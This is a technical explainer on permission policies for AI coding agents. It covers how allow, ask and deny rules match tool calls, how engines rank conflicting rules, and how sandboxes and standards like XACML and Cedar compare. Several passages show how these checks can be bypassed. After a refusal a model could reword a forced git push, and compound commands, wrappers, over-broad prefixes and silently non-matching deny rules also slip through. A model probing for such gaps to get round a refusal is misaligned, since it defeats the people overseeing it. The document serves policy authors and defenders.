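# Permission policies as code for AI agents: how allow, ask and deny rules are matched, ordered, versioned and tested

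## What a permission policy is and where it acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools to do things like run shell commands, read and edit files, fetch web pages and query databases. A permission policy is a set of rules that determines which of these calls run at once, which wait for a person's approval and which the program refuses. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that each contain a policy engine, which is code that takes a tool call and a policy and returns allow, ask or deny. The terms vary slightly (Codex uses "prompt" for ask and "forbidden" for deny, and Gemini CLI uses "ask_user" for ask). The more serious differences are in how the products compare a rule with a call, and in what they do when two rules with different decisions match the same call.

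Such rules are needed because an agent is technically able to do more than a person delegates to it. Someone who wants a failing test fixed may start the agent in a directory that also holds credentials and the project's whole history. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper on a runtime for tool-using agents, describes the model in that position as unreliable rather than malicious, meaning that it may misunderstand a policy, generalise too far from its context, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. A policy works the same way in each case because its rules match on the requested action, not the reason for it.

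### The path of a tool call

A language model can act only by producing output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The application lists the available tools and their inputs, and the model returns a structured request with a tool's name and a JSON object of arguments. The application's own code then runs the operation and sends the output back in the next message. The program that handles these steps for the model is called the harness. Nothing happens to a file or a server until the harness runs the operation, so the policy engine sits between the request and its execution.

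Jin and colleagues write out one turn of their harness as an algorithm:

1. The harness assembles the context (the user's request, the history, the list of tools) and sends it to the model.
2. If the response contains no tool call, the harness returns it as the final answer and the turn ends.
3. Otherwise the harness converts each call into a uniform record with an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and some metadata. For an invalid call it adds an error message to the model's context and drops the call.
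4. The policy engine decides on each remaining call, and the harness logs the decision.
5. On allow, the call joins a list for execution. On deny, the harness adds a denial message to the context. On ask, the harness passes the call to the host application for confirmation: a yes puts the call on the list, a no adds a cancellation message to the context.
6. The harness runs the calls on the list, cleans up the results, adds them to the context and goes back to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds.

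The engine finishes steps 4 and 5 for every call in a response before anything runs. If the model requests two calls together, one that writes a script and one that runs it, the engine evaluates the second before the script exists.

The decision in step 4 is a function of four things:

$$D(t, a, \sigma, P) \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{PROMPT}, \text{DENY}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $\sigma$ the state of the runtime and $P$ the policy in force; PROMPT is Agentao's word for ask. Agentao has a read-only mode in which the engine denies every tool that lacks a read-only flag, and Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* describes rules that apply only in interactive sessions. The same call under the same policy can therefore get different decisions in different states, so anyone who tests a policy has to fix the state as well as the call.

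A single rule, in the same notation, is a tuple $r = \langle q_n, q_a, q_s, o \rangle$: a condition on the tool's name, a condition on its arguments, a condition on the state, and an outcome. The rule matches a call when all three conditions hold. Since $D$ must return a decision for every call, including those that no rule matches, a policy also needs a default. TanStack, a publisher of open-source libraries for web developers, has a policy format that it translates into the permissions of several harnesses. The default in this format is ask unless the policy's author picks another, and TanStack describes deny as the strictest choice, for untrusted or production runs. In Agentao the default depends on the tool. It is ask if the tool is marked as needing confirmation and allow if it is not. Jin and colleagues call their procedure conservative, which is accurate for malformed calls and unknown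 tools. However, a known tool without the mark runs unless a rule or built-in check stops it, so the protection depends heavily on which tools were marked.

Some tool calls run before a policy engine in the harness can check them. Anthropic runs its API's web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and the application usually receives the request and the result together. The application can leave such a tool switched off, but the policy engine cannot decide on individual calls.

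### Approval and refusal

When the decision is ask, the harness stops and waits for an answer. Developers who build on Claude Code through its Agent SDK supply a function that asks a person, and Anthropic notes in its guide to user input that this function can stay pending indefinitely. Besides approving or denying the call, the person can change its arguments before the tool runs, so that the executed call differs from the one the model requested, or save a rule so that matching calls skip the question next time.

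An ask rule can act as a deny rule when nobody is there to answer the prompt. Gemini CLI treats ask as deny in non-interactive runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code has a "dontAsk" mode with the same effect. So a policy file that only interrupts a developer at a desk can stop an overnight job from finishing.

A refusal need not end the agent's work. The harness normally reports it to the model, and whoever wrote the rule often controls the wording. Gemini CLI rules have an optional field for a message that goes to both the model and the user. For Codex, OpenAI's *Rules* describes a "justification" field that may appear in rejection messages, and recommends that a forbidding rule name an alternative where there is one, such as a different search command. Ordinary failures reach the model in much the same way. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for example, has developers return a network error as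 a tool result with an error flag. The wording of a refusal therefore matters, because retrying makes sense after a network error but seldom after a refusal.

According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code's response to a person's "No" depends on whether they add a comment. If they do, Claude Code sends the comment to the model as the reason and the work continues. If they select "No" without a comment in the main conversation, Claude Code stops the turn. When a rule denies an entire tool, both Claude Code and Gemini CLI remove that tool from what the model receives, so the model has no such tool to request.

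The refusal message also becomes input for the model, which may then try another way to achieve the same result. Whether the policy covers that attempt depends on how its patterns match.

### Policy as code, and why a prompt is not a policy

Policy as code follows the model of infrastructure as code. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes how teams stopped configuring servers by hand, wrote the desired state into version-controlled files, and let automation apply it. For agent permissions, the rules sit in a machine-readable file under version control. Colleagues can review changes to the file, and its authors can test it. A deterministic program evaluates the rules, so the same call in the same state under the same rules always gets the same decision.

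The coding agents use different formats for their rules. Claude Code reads them from JSON settings files, which a team can share by committing them to its repository. Gemini CLI uses TOML, a plain configuration format. Codex uses Starlark, a language with Python-like syntax that the engine can run without side effects such as touching the filesystem. A Codex rule can include example commands that it should and should not match, which Codex checks as tests when it loads the file. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows part of the company's own rule file, including a rule with a one-line justification that allows two subcommands of the GitHub command-line tool, for viewing and listing pull requests.

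Some checks outside the model are not policy as code in this sense. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, for example, a second model, a classifier, reviews many actions that would otherwise go to a person. The classifier can block a call, but nobody can tell beforehand what it will decide by reading a file.

The more common substitute for a policy is an instruction, such as telling the agent never to force-push. It is written in the prompt or in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads into the model's context. The instruction influences what the model requests but not what the harness will run. Anthropic's documentation describes permission rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and Jin and colleagues do not consider natural-language instructions a reliable security boundary.

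South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the fullest argument for this view. Their paper proposes credentials that prove on whose behalf an agent acts, and it has to settle how a user should state the limits of that authority. They find prompts inadequate as the sole means, for several reasons:

- Users may misinstruct the agent, so that even perfect obedience gives the wrong result.
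- Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, can override or redirect what the user wrote.
- Prompts are harder to audit than structured permissions.
- Ordinary language is imprecise. "Sensitive data" and "private emails" mean different things in different contexts, and the trouble grows when two instructions conflict.

A file rule such as "this directory is read-only" avoids most of these problems because conventional software can enforce it without interpreting anything. It doesn't prevent misinstruction, since people can write the wrong rule as easily as the wrong sentence, and the engine will enforce it as written. But the file gives reviewers an exact rule to check for mistakes.

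South and colleagues acknowledge that structured rules suit resources, which one can list, but fit tasks poorly, since no set of path patterns expresses "draft a financial report". They add that rule sets grow long and need rewriting for each new environment, while natural language is easier for non-specialists and carries nuance that rules lose. They propose that a person write the limits in plain words, a language model translate them into rules, the person correct and approve the result, and ordinary software enforce it. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work. Their case against prompts concerns what prompts can guarantee, and controlled experiments are needed to show how much instruction files change an agent's behaviour in practice.

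### Sandboxes and MCP servers

A sandbox is a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on a program and everything it starts. A permission rule applies to the agent's request. A rule against reading a secrets file therefore blocks the agent's file tool but not a Python script that opens the file itself, while a sandbox that blocks access to the file stops both. In Codex, the rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox, so a command that matches an allow rule runs without the sandbox or a prompt.

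An MCP server is an outside program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). The agent application connects to these servers and exchanges messages with them in a standard format (Model Context Protocol, 2025). One agent may therefore have tools from several organisations, and a policy has to name them along with the built-in ones. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle that later calls include as an ordinary tool argument, so a policy engine can inspect it.

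### An example policy

The following policy has five rules and a default. Its notation isn't specific to any product. A star (`*`) matches any text, and a double star (`**`) does the same in file paths.

```
A   allow   shell   git *
B   ask     shell   git push *
C   deny    shell   git push --force *
D   allow   read    repo/**
E   deny    read    **/.env
default: ask
```

The author's intentions are easy to guess. The agent may use git freely, except that a person should approve anything that sends commits to a shared server, and nobody wants a forced push, which can overwrite the history there. The agent may read the project, except for files named `.env`, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. Six calls put the policy to work:

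| Call | Matching rules |
|---|---|
| 1. `git status` | A |
| 2. `git push origin main` | A, B |
| 3. `git push --force origin main` | A, B, C |
| 4. `git push origin main --force` | A, B |
| 5. read `repo/.env` | D, E |
| 6. `npm test` | none |

Calls 2 to 5 each match at least two rules that conflict because they give different decisions. The author wrote B as a deliberate exception to A, and E as a deliberate exception to D. Deciding these calls requires an order of precedence, which differs between engines.

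Calls 3 and 4 do the same thing, because git also accepts the force option at the end of the command. Rule C matches only when the option directly follows `push`, so a model could get around it by sending call 4 after call 3 is refused. Rule A is over-broad, meaning that it matches calls its author did not have in mind. For example, `git *` also covers commands with git's `-c` option, which Anthropic warns can make git run a program of the caller's choosing. No rule matches call 6, so the default applies, as it will to every command the author forgot.

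### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether a policy like this one does what its author wants. Vendors' documentation describes how an engine is meant to behave, but it can contradict itself. For example, Gemini CLI's table of policy tiers assigns base number 4 to users' rules and 5 to administrators' rules, while the worked examples below it use 3 and 4. A release's source code resolves such contradictions for that release.

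A proof about a rule set can cover every possible call, but it holds for a mathematical model of the engine, and the real matcher may behave differently. A dry run evaluates the policy on actual calls without enforcing the decisions. It catches surprises that nobody thought to write a proof about, but it gives no information about calls outside the sample. Controlled experiments vary one thing, such as whether an instruction file is present, so researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to it, at least for the models and tasks tested. Records of real use show which rules people write and which requests they approve in their own work, but researchers have to infer what they would have done under a different policy.

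## How a rule matches a tool call

Most rules consist of a tool name and a pattern for its arguments. Public information about how engines match these rules to calls comes largely from vendors' documentation, which describes intended behaviour. For one study, *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

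### The parts of a match

The shortest rule names only a tool. Claude Code's shell tool is called `Bash`, so the rule `Bash` matches every shell command. The rule must use the tool's internal name. For example, Claude Code's transcript labels the `TaskStop` tool "Stop Task", and Anthropic notes that a rule written with that label doesn't match. The names of tools from MCP servers include the server, in the form `mcp__<server>__<tool>`, so one wildcard can cover all of a server's tools. Gemini CLI can also match a tool's hints about itself, such as a read-only flag. The tool's developer sets the flag, so a rule that allows every tool with it depends on each developer's honesty.

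When a rule also has a pattern, the engine must select the argument to compare it with. Zed's *Tool Permissions*, which documents a code editor with a built-in agent, lists the input for each tool: the command for the terminal, the path for a file edit, both paths for a move, and the URL for a fetch. OpenCode's *Permissions* has a similar list. For the `grep` tool, which searches files for text, OpenCode compares the pattern with the search expression, not the directory, so a `grep` rule for `secrets/*` doesn't keep searches out of `secrets`. The rules in Docker's *Permissions* include the argument's name, as in `shell:cmd=git push*`, which makes this mistake less likely.

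In Claude Code, deny and ask rules can match on additional arguments of a tool call. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` in the deny list blocks a call that would start a helper agent on Opus. The engine compares the rule with the literal value in the call, so this rule matches `opus` but not the full model identifier, and it doesn't match a call that omits the model.

Path patterns also need a starting point. Claude Code uses the syntax of gitignore files, in which `*` stays within one directory level and `**` crosses levels, with four possible anchors:

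| Pattern | Starts from |
|---|---|
| `//path` | the root of the filesystem |
| `~/path` | the user's home directory |
| `/path` | a directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule |
| `path` or `./path` | the current directory |

The single slash can mislead people used to Unix paths. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings blocks `~/.claude/secrets`, not a `secrets` directory in the project. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a May 2026 edition of the same documentation, shows how the anchor changes which files a rule like E in the example policy covers. `Read(**/.env)` blocks files named `.env` in the current directory and below it, but not in a parent directory or another project. `Read(//**/.env)` blocks them anywhere on the machine.

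Neither version covers a file named `.env.local`. OpenCode's default rules have a second pattern, `*.env.*`, for such names, and an exception for `.env.example`. In OpenCode a single `*` matches across directory levels, so a path pattern copied from one product to the other can match different files.

For web requests, Claude Code matches rules against the host name only. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` matches only that host, and `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not the host itself. In `example.*`, the star can't match a dot, so the pattern matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, a domain that an attacker could set up. Zed matches a regular expression against the whole URL. One of its sample allow rules, `github\.com`, has no anchors, so it matches any URL that contains that text, on any host.

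Some rules depend on subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. In Claude Code, putting `Agent(Explore)` in the deny list stops the main agent from starting the subagent named Explore. In Gemini CLI, a rule can do the same by using the subagent's name as the tool name, and a separate `subagent` field limits a rule to calls made by one subagent. In OpenCode, each agent can have its own rules, and a custom subagent's permissions are not limited by its parent's, so an agent whose rules forbid edits may be able to start one that can edit.

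### Three ways to match a shell command

Shell commands are the hard case, because one text argument can express almost any operation.

Claude Code compares the pattern with the command as text. A star matches any text, including spaces, and everything before the first star must appear as written. A space before a final star affects the match, so `ls *` matches `ls` and `ls -la` but not `lsof`, while `ls*` matches all three.

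Codex splits the command into a list of words, as the operating system receives it, and compares the first words with the list in the rule. Each position in the rule holds either one word or a set of alternatives, so `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` matches GitHub's `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` commands. The rule matches regardless of what follows this prefix.

Gemini CLI writes the call's arguments as a JSON string and tests a regular expression on it. Two shorthand fields, `commandPrefix` and `commandRegex`, let authors leave out the JSON part of the expression, but the test still runs on the whole JSON string. Call 6 becomes `{"command":"npm test"}`. A rule with the expression `npm test$` doesn't match it, because `$` stands for the end of the whole string and the characters `"}` follow the command.

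Rule C of the example policy denies `git push --force *`. In the three formats it gives these results:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C | `Bash(git push --force *)` | `["git", "push", "--force"]` | `commandPrefix = "git push --force"` |
| Call 3: `git push --force origin main` | match | match | match |
| Call 4: `git push origin main --force` | no match | no match | no match |
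| `git push --force-with-lease origin main` | no match | no match | match, on a literal reading of the documentation |

Call 4 doesn't match any of the three versions of the rule, because each comparison starts at the front of the command and reaches `origin` where the rule requires `--force`. OpenAI explains its format with an example of the same effect, in which a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` because an option comes between `pr` and `view`. Call 4 still matches rules A and B, so precedence determines whether a person gets to see it.

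The last row concerns `--force-with-lease`, a more careful git option than `--force` that refuses to overwrite a remote branch that has changed unexpectedly. Gemini CLI's documentation defines a prefix as a string that the command starts with, so by that definition a prefix ending in `--force` also matches `--force-with-lease`. The source code may also require the prefix to end at a word boundary.

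An author could widen the Claude Code rule to `git push *--force*`, which matches calls 3 and 4. It also matches the safer option, and it still misses any forced push written another way. Codex rules can't match a word regardless of its position in the command, so a user would have to forbid or prompt for every `git push`. That rule interrupts more harmless pushes, but its author doesn't have to anticipate every form of the option.

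### Compound commands

One line of shell can hold several commands. For example, `git status && npm test` runs the tests if the first command succeeds. The star in rule A (`git *`) matches any text, so a naive comparison would approve this whole line, and would also approve any other command after the `&&`.

JetBrains leaves this problem to the rule's author. For its coding agent Junie, JetBrains recommends regular expressions that exclude characters such as `;`, `|` and `&` from an argument, so that one pattern can't cover several commands. Most of the other engines split the line first and compare each part with the rules. Ordering the decisions as allow < ask < deny, the result for a line with parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is

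$$D(c_1, \dots, c_n) = \max_i D(c_i)$$

Codex and OpenCode both document this strictest-result rule. The harness can only run or refuse the whole line, so every part that might run needs permission, and stopping one part means refusing them all. Under the example policy, `git status && npm test` triggers a prompt because no rule covers `npm test`. If the second command is `git push --force origin main` instead, and deny takes precedence for that command, the harness refuses the whole line.

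The engines split shell commands at different points. Claude Code recognises seven separators, including the line break, and applies deny and ask rules even to commands nested in a loop or a substitution (a command whose output the shell inserts into another command). GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* requires a split at top-level operators and line breaks but not inside quotes or substitutions, so a nested command stays part of the surrounding text. Codex splits a script only if it consists of ordinary words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script has a redirection, variable, wildcard or control flow, Codex treats the entire script as one call to the shell.

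OpenAI describes that last choice as conservative, which is true for allow rules. Once the script is a single unit, an allow rule for `git add` no longer matches, so it can't approve a command hidden later in the script. But a forbidding rule for `git push --force` no longer matches either, so the outcome depends on the sandbox and the approval settings. Treating the script as one unit also makes a rule that allows the shell itself, such as `["bash", "-lc"]`, dangerous, because it would approve every script that Codex doesn't split.

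The products handle redirection very differently. Suppose a rule allows `git log` and the model requests `git log > history.txt`. Claude Code also checks the target file against the rules for editing files. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation unless the matching rule has a field that permits redirection. In Codex, the `git log` rule doesn't match the redirected command.

Sometimes the engine can't fully parse a command. Claude Code asks for approval when this happens with a command that would otherwise count as read-only, and it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters. An allow rule for `npm` doesn't approve an incomplete line such as `npm test &&`. OpenCode's experimental scanner returns an error rather than a permission denial when it can't parse a command. A model could treat the error as an ordinary fault and try again.

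A parser can also misread a command without reporting an error. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the VS Code editor, warns that the editor parses zsh and fish commands with a bash grammar and may miss differences in syntax.

Splitting a line correctly isn't always enough, because two harmless parts can be risky together. Claude Code runs `cd` within the project and read-only git commands without a prompt. It prompts when one line combines the two and `cd` changes the directory, because git can run programs named in the new directory's configuration. The formula above would return allow here, so Claude Code needs an extra check on the combination. VS Code has an option to compare a rule with the full line instead of its parts, and Zed checks its built-in rules against both.

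### Narrow allow rules, wide deny rules

When it is unclear whether a rule matches a call, the policy engine should read allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. An allow rule that matches too much lets commands run that nobody approved, and a deny rule that matches too little may let a harmful call through. The safer reading can still cause unnecessary prompts or block legitimate work. Claude Code reads rules this way in several places, so the same pattern can cover different calls depending on which list it is in.

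Symbolic links are the clearest case. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path, so a request to read it involves two paths, the one requested and the one it leads to. For a pattern that matches a set of paths $S$, Claude Code's tests are

$$\text{allow: } p \in S \text{ and } r(p) \in S \qquad\qquad \text{deny: } p \in S \text{ or } r(p) \in S$$

where $p$ is the requested path and $r(p)$ the file it resolves to. Take a link `repo/settings` that leads to `repo/.env`. Both paths lie inside the project, so rule D matches. The second also matches rule E, so the deny rule applies although the requested name looks innocent. If the link leads to a file outside the project instead, rule D doesn't match, and with no other rule the default applies.

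A pattern with a single directory name also matches more broadly in a deny rule than in an allow rule. `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` directory directly under the current one when it is an allow rule, but covers any directory named `src`, at any depth, when it is a deny rule. Patterns with more than one directory name, such as `src/components/**`, match the same way in both.

In Claude Code, deny rules can match tool names more broadly than allow rules can. A deny rule may use the pattern `mcp__*` to block every tool from every MCP server. Claude Code ignores that pattern in an allow rule, where a wildcard may appear only after the literal name of one server. Without this restriction, an allow rule written for the current servers would also approve tools from any server added later.

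Claude Code also matches deny rules more broadly than allow rules when a command starts with variable assignments. For example, `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/` sets a variable for one run of `rm`. A deny rule for `rm` matches whatever variables are set, but an allow rule for `rm` matches only if Anthropic lists those variables as safe, because a variable can change what a program does. Only deny and ask rules can match named arguments, since Anthropic reasons that one acceptable argument value doesn't show that the whole call is safe.

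Other harnesses make their deny patterns catch more commands by cleaning up the command text before matching. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, an open-source harness, removes certain disguises from the text and checks the resulting versions against 47 patterns for dangerous commands.

Matching allow and deny rules differently makes a policy safer but harder to read. A reviewer who sees `src/**` has to know which list it is in to know what it covers, and moving it from deny to allow changes both the decision and what the pattern covers. OpenCode's documentation describes one wildcard syntax for all decisions, which is simpler but leaves it to the author to write allow rules narrowly.

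### Patterns that match too much

A prefix rule matches any command that starts with the specified words, whatever follows them. This is safe when those words determine what the program will do. Otherwise, the rule is too broad.

In git, the subcommand determines the operation, so a wildcard before it removes most of the rule's control over what runs. An author might write `Bash(git * main)` with `git checkout main` in mind, but the rule also matches `git push origin main` and allows any git option before the subcommand. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 included this pattern in a sample allow list, next to `Bash(* --version)`, which matches any program. The current documentation explains the danger of both, and Claude Code now warns at startup when an allow rule has a star before the subcommand.

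Rule A of the example policy, `git *`, has the same fault. The fix is to list the subcommands the author intended, such as `git status *`, `git log *` and `git diff *`, and let the default apply to the others.

The number of words that identify an operation varies by program. According to Barbaste and colleagues, when a user permanently allows a command, OpenCode looks up the command in a table of about 130 entries, which gives two words for git and three for `npm run`. Approving one commit this way therefore saves the rule `git commit *`, not `git *`. A language model generated the table, according to the study, and a wrong entry would make the saved rule too broad or too narrow.

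Some programs run other programs, and a prefix rule for one of these restricts what it can run only if the prefix includes the inner command. `devbox run` starts a command inside a prepared development environment, so an allow rule for `devbox run *` approves any command that follows, including `rm -rf .`, which deletes files. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

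Claude Code removes a few simple wrappers from a command before matching it, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. For other wrappers, such as `watch`, it ignores prefix rules and, in manual mode, prompts the user. The list of wrappers it removes is fixed and doesn't include `npx` or `docker exec`.

Call 6 has a milder version of the problem, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` defines. If the agent may edit that file, a rule that allows `npm test` also allows any command the agent writes into that script.

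Deny rules can be over-broad as well. Zed's sample rules block edits to any path that matches `\.env`. This protects `.env` and `.env.local`, but it also blocks edits to a harmless source file named `config.environment.ts`. Zed warns that a typo in a deny pattern blocks legitimate actions. The rule's author finds out about such an error because work stops.

### Patterns that match nothing

A deny rule that never matches gives no sign that it is broken. The engine loads the file, the agent works normally, and the author believes the rule is in force. An allow rule with the same fault causes an unexpected prompt, so the mistake is most likely to go unnoticed in deny rules, which matter most.

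An underscore in an MCP server's name can stop a Gemini CLI rule from matching. The engine gives MCP tools names of the form `mcp_server_tool` and later finds the server's name by splitting at the first underscore after `mcp_`. For a tool called `search` on a server called `my-server`, the full name is `mcp_my-server_search`, and the split correctly gives `my-server`. If the server is called `my_server`, the full name is `mcp_my_server_search`, and the parser finds a server `my` with a tool `server_search`. A rule for `my_server` may then match nothing, and Gemini CLI's documentation warns that security policies can "fail silently" for this reason. It advises against underscores in server names, but whoever writes the policy may not have chosen the name.

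Claude Code similarly accepts a deny rule such as `Grep(docs/**)` but never checks searches against it, because it checks file access only against `Read` and `Edit` rules. The author has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. Claude Code does warn at startup when a deny or ask rule names a tool that doesn't exist, but it skips this check for names that contain an underscore. Every MCP tool's name contains underscores, so a typo in a rule for an MCP tool gets no warning.

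Example commands stored with a rule, as in Codex, catch many of these errors when the file loads, if the author includes a call the rule should stop.

### The limit of matching on text

Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule on a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Both limits arise because the engine compares the text of a command. Many different commands can start the same program, so adding patterns catches more of them but can't catch them all. A command's effect can also depend on files, variables and settings that the engine doesn't examine.

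The limit most affects rules that try to control a program's arguments. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and cites a rule meant to restrict `curl`, a command-line download tool, to GitHub addresses. It suggests denying download tools in the shell and allowing the agent's own web tool for chosen domains. The web tool receives the address as a separate argument, so the engine can compare the host name without interpreting a command. Anthropic still advises adding a sandbox where the restriction must hold.

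A sandbox doesn't rely on the command's text, but the protection it adds depends on its settings. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands in that editor can by default write only to temporary files and the open project, excluding git's own data, and have no network access unless the user approves it. They can still read most of the filesystem, so this default wouldn't replace rule E. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies paths from the permission rules, so a `Read` deny rule for `.env` can also block a script that opens the file itself.

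Sandboxes have gaps too, because they may contain bugs and they enforce only the limits someone set. Zed points out that a program outside the sandbox may later run something the agent wrote inside it, as when a developer runs a build file the agent changed. Some harnesses have no built-in sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found none in OpenCode or in Mistral's coding agent Vibe, so users have to add isolation themselves.

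A sandbox cannot replace rules B and C either. Ordinary and forced pushes connect to the same server, so a network limit cannot allow one and block the other. The permission rule can distinguish them, but only when the command takes a form its author anticipated. To stop forced pushes however the agent writes the command, the team has to configure the git server to reject them.

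## Which rule wins when several match

When matching rules conflict, as they do for calls 2 to 5 of the example policy, agent products use at least five different methods to decide which rule wins. Depending on the method, rules A to E can block a forced push or let it run without a prompt.

### Five methods of precedence

In Claude Code, Codex and Zed, the strictest matching decision wins. If $M(c)$ is the set of rules that match a call $c$, and $d(r)$ is the decision of rule $r$, then

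$$D(c) = \max_{r \in M(c)} d(r), \qquad \text{allow} < \text{ask} < \text{deny}$$

When several rules match a command, the strictest one wins, just as the strictest result for any part of a compound command decides the whole line. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A rule's specificity doesn't matter, so a deny rule for `aws *` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command.

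In Gemini CLI, each rule has a priority number $p(r)$, and the matching rule with the highest number decides:

$$D(c) = d(r^*), \qquad r^* = \arg\max_{r \in M(c)} p(r)$$

Two other methods rank rules by their position in the list. In OpenCode, the last matching rule wins. Barbaste and colleagues found this in the source code, and OpenCode's documentation confirms it. Kilo's *Agent Permissions* describes the same method for another coding agent. In Auggie, Augment Code's command-line agent, the first matching rule wins. The first match also wins in Amp, according to its *Permissions Reference*, although Amp now calls this rule format legacy and recommends that users write their own policy plugins.

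The fifth method checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. This order is used by A3S Code's *a3s-code-core 3.2.1*, a library for building agents into other programs, by Docker's agent, and by Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which operates cloud systems. It is the first formula with two decisions swapped, so that ask < allow < deny. When both match a call, an allow rule therefore overrides an ask rule. Microsoft presents this as a convenience, because a user who has already checked a tool can add an allow rule for one conversation and skip the approval.

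In A3S Code, the default decision is also ask, so under this order an ask rule decides only calls that would have led to a prompt anyway. Ask rules have an effect only if the policy author changes the default to allow or deny.

Some harnesses have few or no rules to rank. In the July 2026 releases that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Pi runs its built-in tools without a check, and Mini-SWE-Agent mainly limits steps, cost and time. OpenHands combines risk ratings instead of rules. Several analysers rate each action, the highest-risk rating applies, and an analyser that fails counts as a high-risk rating. The study describes how each harness works but doesn't measure which method prevents more harm. Its description of Claude Code relies on a circulated snapshot of the source code.

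### The example under each method

The table shows the decisions for the six calls, with the default set to ask. For the two methods that depend on order, it shows the decisions with the rules in their written order, A to E, and in reverse.

| Call | Strictest wins | Deny, allow, ask | Last match, A to E | First match, A to E | Last match, E to A | First match, E to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
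| 1. `git status` | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 2. `git push origin main` | ask | allow | ask | allow | allow | ask |
| 3. `git push --force origin main` | deny | deny | deny | allow | allow | deny |
| 4. `git push origin main --force` | ask | allow | ask | allow | allow | ask |
| 5. read `repo/.env` | deny | deny | deny | allow | allow | deny |
| 6. `npm test` | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask |

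The general rules come first and the exceptions after them, which is the order Kilo recommends for its last-match engine. Under first match, rule A matches every git command, so the engine never reaches B or C. Rule E still blocks `.env` files, but only those outside the project, which rule D doesn't match.

Reversing a list of rules swaps the results of first-match and last-match evaluation, because the first match becomes the last. A syntax check won't catch the wrong order, since each rule is valid in either position. Someone who moves a policy from OpenCode to Auggie has to reverse the order of the rules as well as translate them.

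If rules are checked in the order deny, allow, ask, the two denied calls are still blocked, but both ordinary-looking pushes run without a prompt. One of them is call 4, the forced push that rule C fails to match. Under strictest-wins, rule B would still send that call to a person, but in this order rule A takes precedence over rule B.

Docker advises policy writers to narrow or remove the allow rule wherever they want confirmation. Under the order deny, allow, ask, replacing `git *` with a list of harmless subcommands restores the prompt for calls 2 and 4. The same change only partly fixes the first-match list in A to E order. Rule B would then match call 3 before rule C does, so the engine would ask a person to approve the forced push instead of refusing it, and the agent could still read `repo/.env`.

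With priority numbers, the result depends on the numbers the author picks. Giving A and D priority 100, B and E 200, and C 300 produces the same decisions as strictest-wins. Raising A to 400 would allow every git call in the table. Gemini CLI's documentation doesn't specify how the engine breaks ties, so rules that conflict should have different numbers.

### Combining algorithms in XACML and Cedar

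Access-control engineers named most of these methods before coding agents existed. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language*, or XACML, is a standard XML format for access policies. It uses the term "combining algorithm" for the procedure that turns the results of several rules into one decision, and each policy names the algorithm it uses. Three of the standard algorithms are:

- deny-overrides, in which a single deny settles the result;
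- permit-overrides, in which a single permit does;
- first-applicable, in which the first rule that applies decides.

Strictest-wins is XACML's deny-overrides algorithm with a third decision, ask, added. Auggie's method is XACML's first-applicable. The ITU edition of the standard lists eight current algorithms, and none of them is last-match (ITU, 2013). An XACML author can get the same result as last-match by reversing the list of rules and choosing first-applicable, or by defining a new algorithm, which OASIS permits.

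XACML rules have only two effects, permit and deny, so the standard has no direct equivalent of ask. The closest feature is an obligation, an operation that the enforcing program should carry out along with the decision. A policy author could express ask as a permit with an obligation to get someone's approval first.

Cedar is a more recent policy language, which AWS designed and released as open source. Its engine has one fixed method:

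1. If any forbid policy matches the request, the result is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy matches, the result is allow.
3. If nothing matches, the result is deny.

The order of Cedar policies does not affect the decision. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that the Cedar team proved this property with automated reasoning, along with default deny and the precedence of forbid over permit. These rules make policies easier to read. A forbid policy blocks the same requests whatever permits exist now or are added later, so a reviewer can check it without reading the rest of the file.

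Cedar skips a policy when evaluating it causes an error. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could then make the application deny everything. However, a skipped forbid policy no longer blocks anything. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so the application can still refuse the request. OpenHands, by contrast, treats a broken analyser as a high-risk rating.

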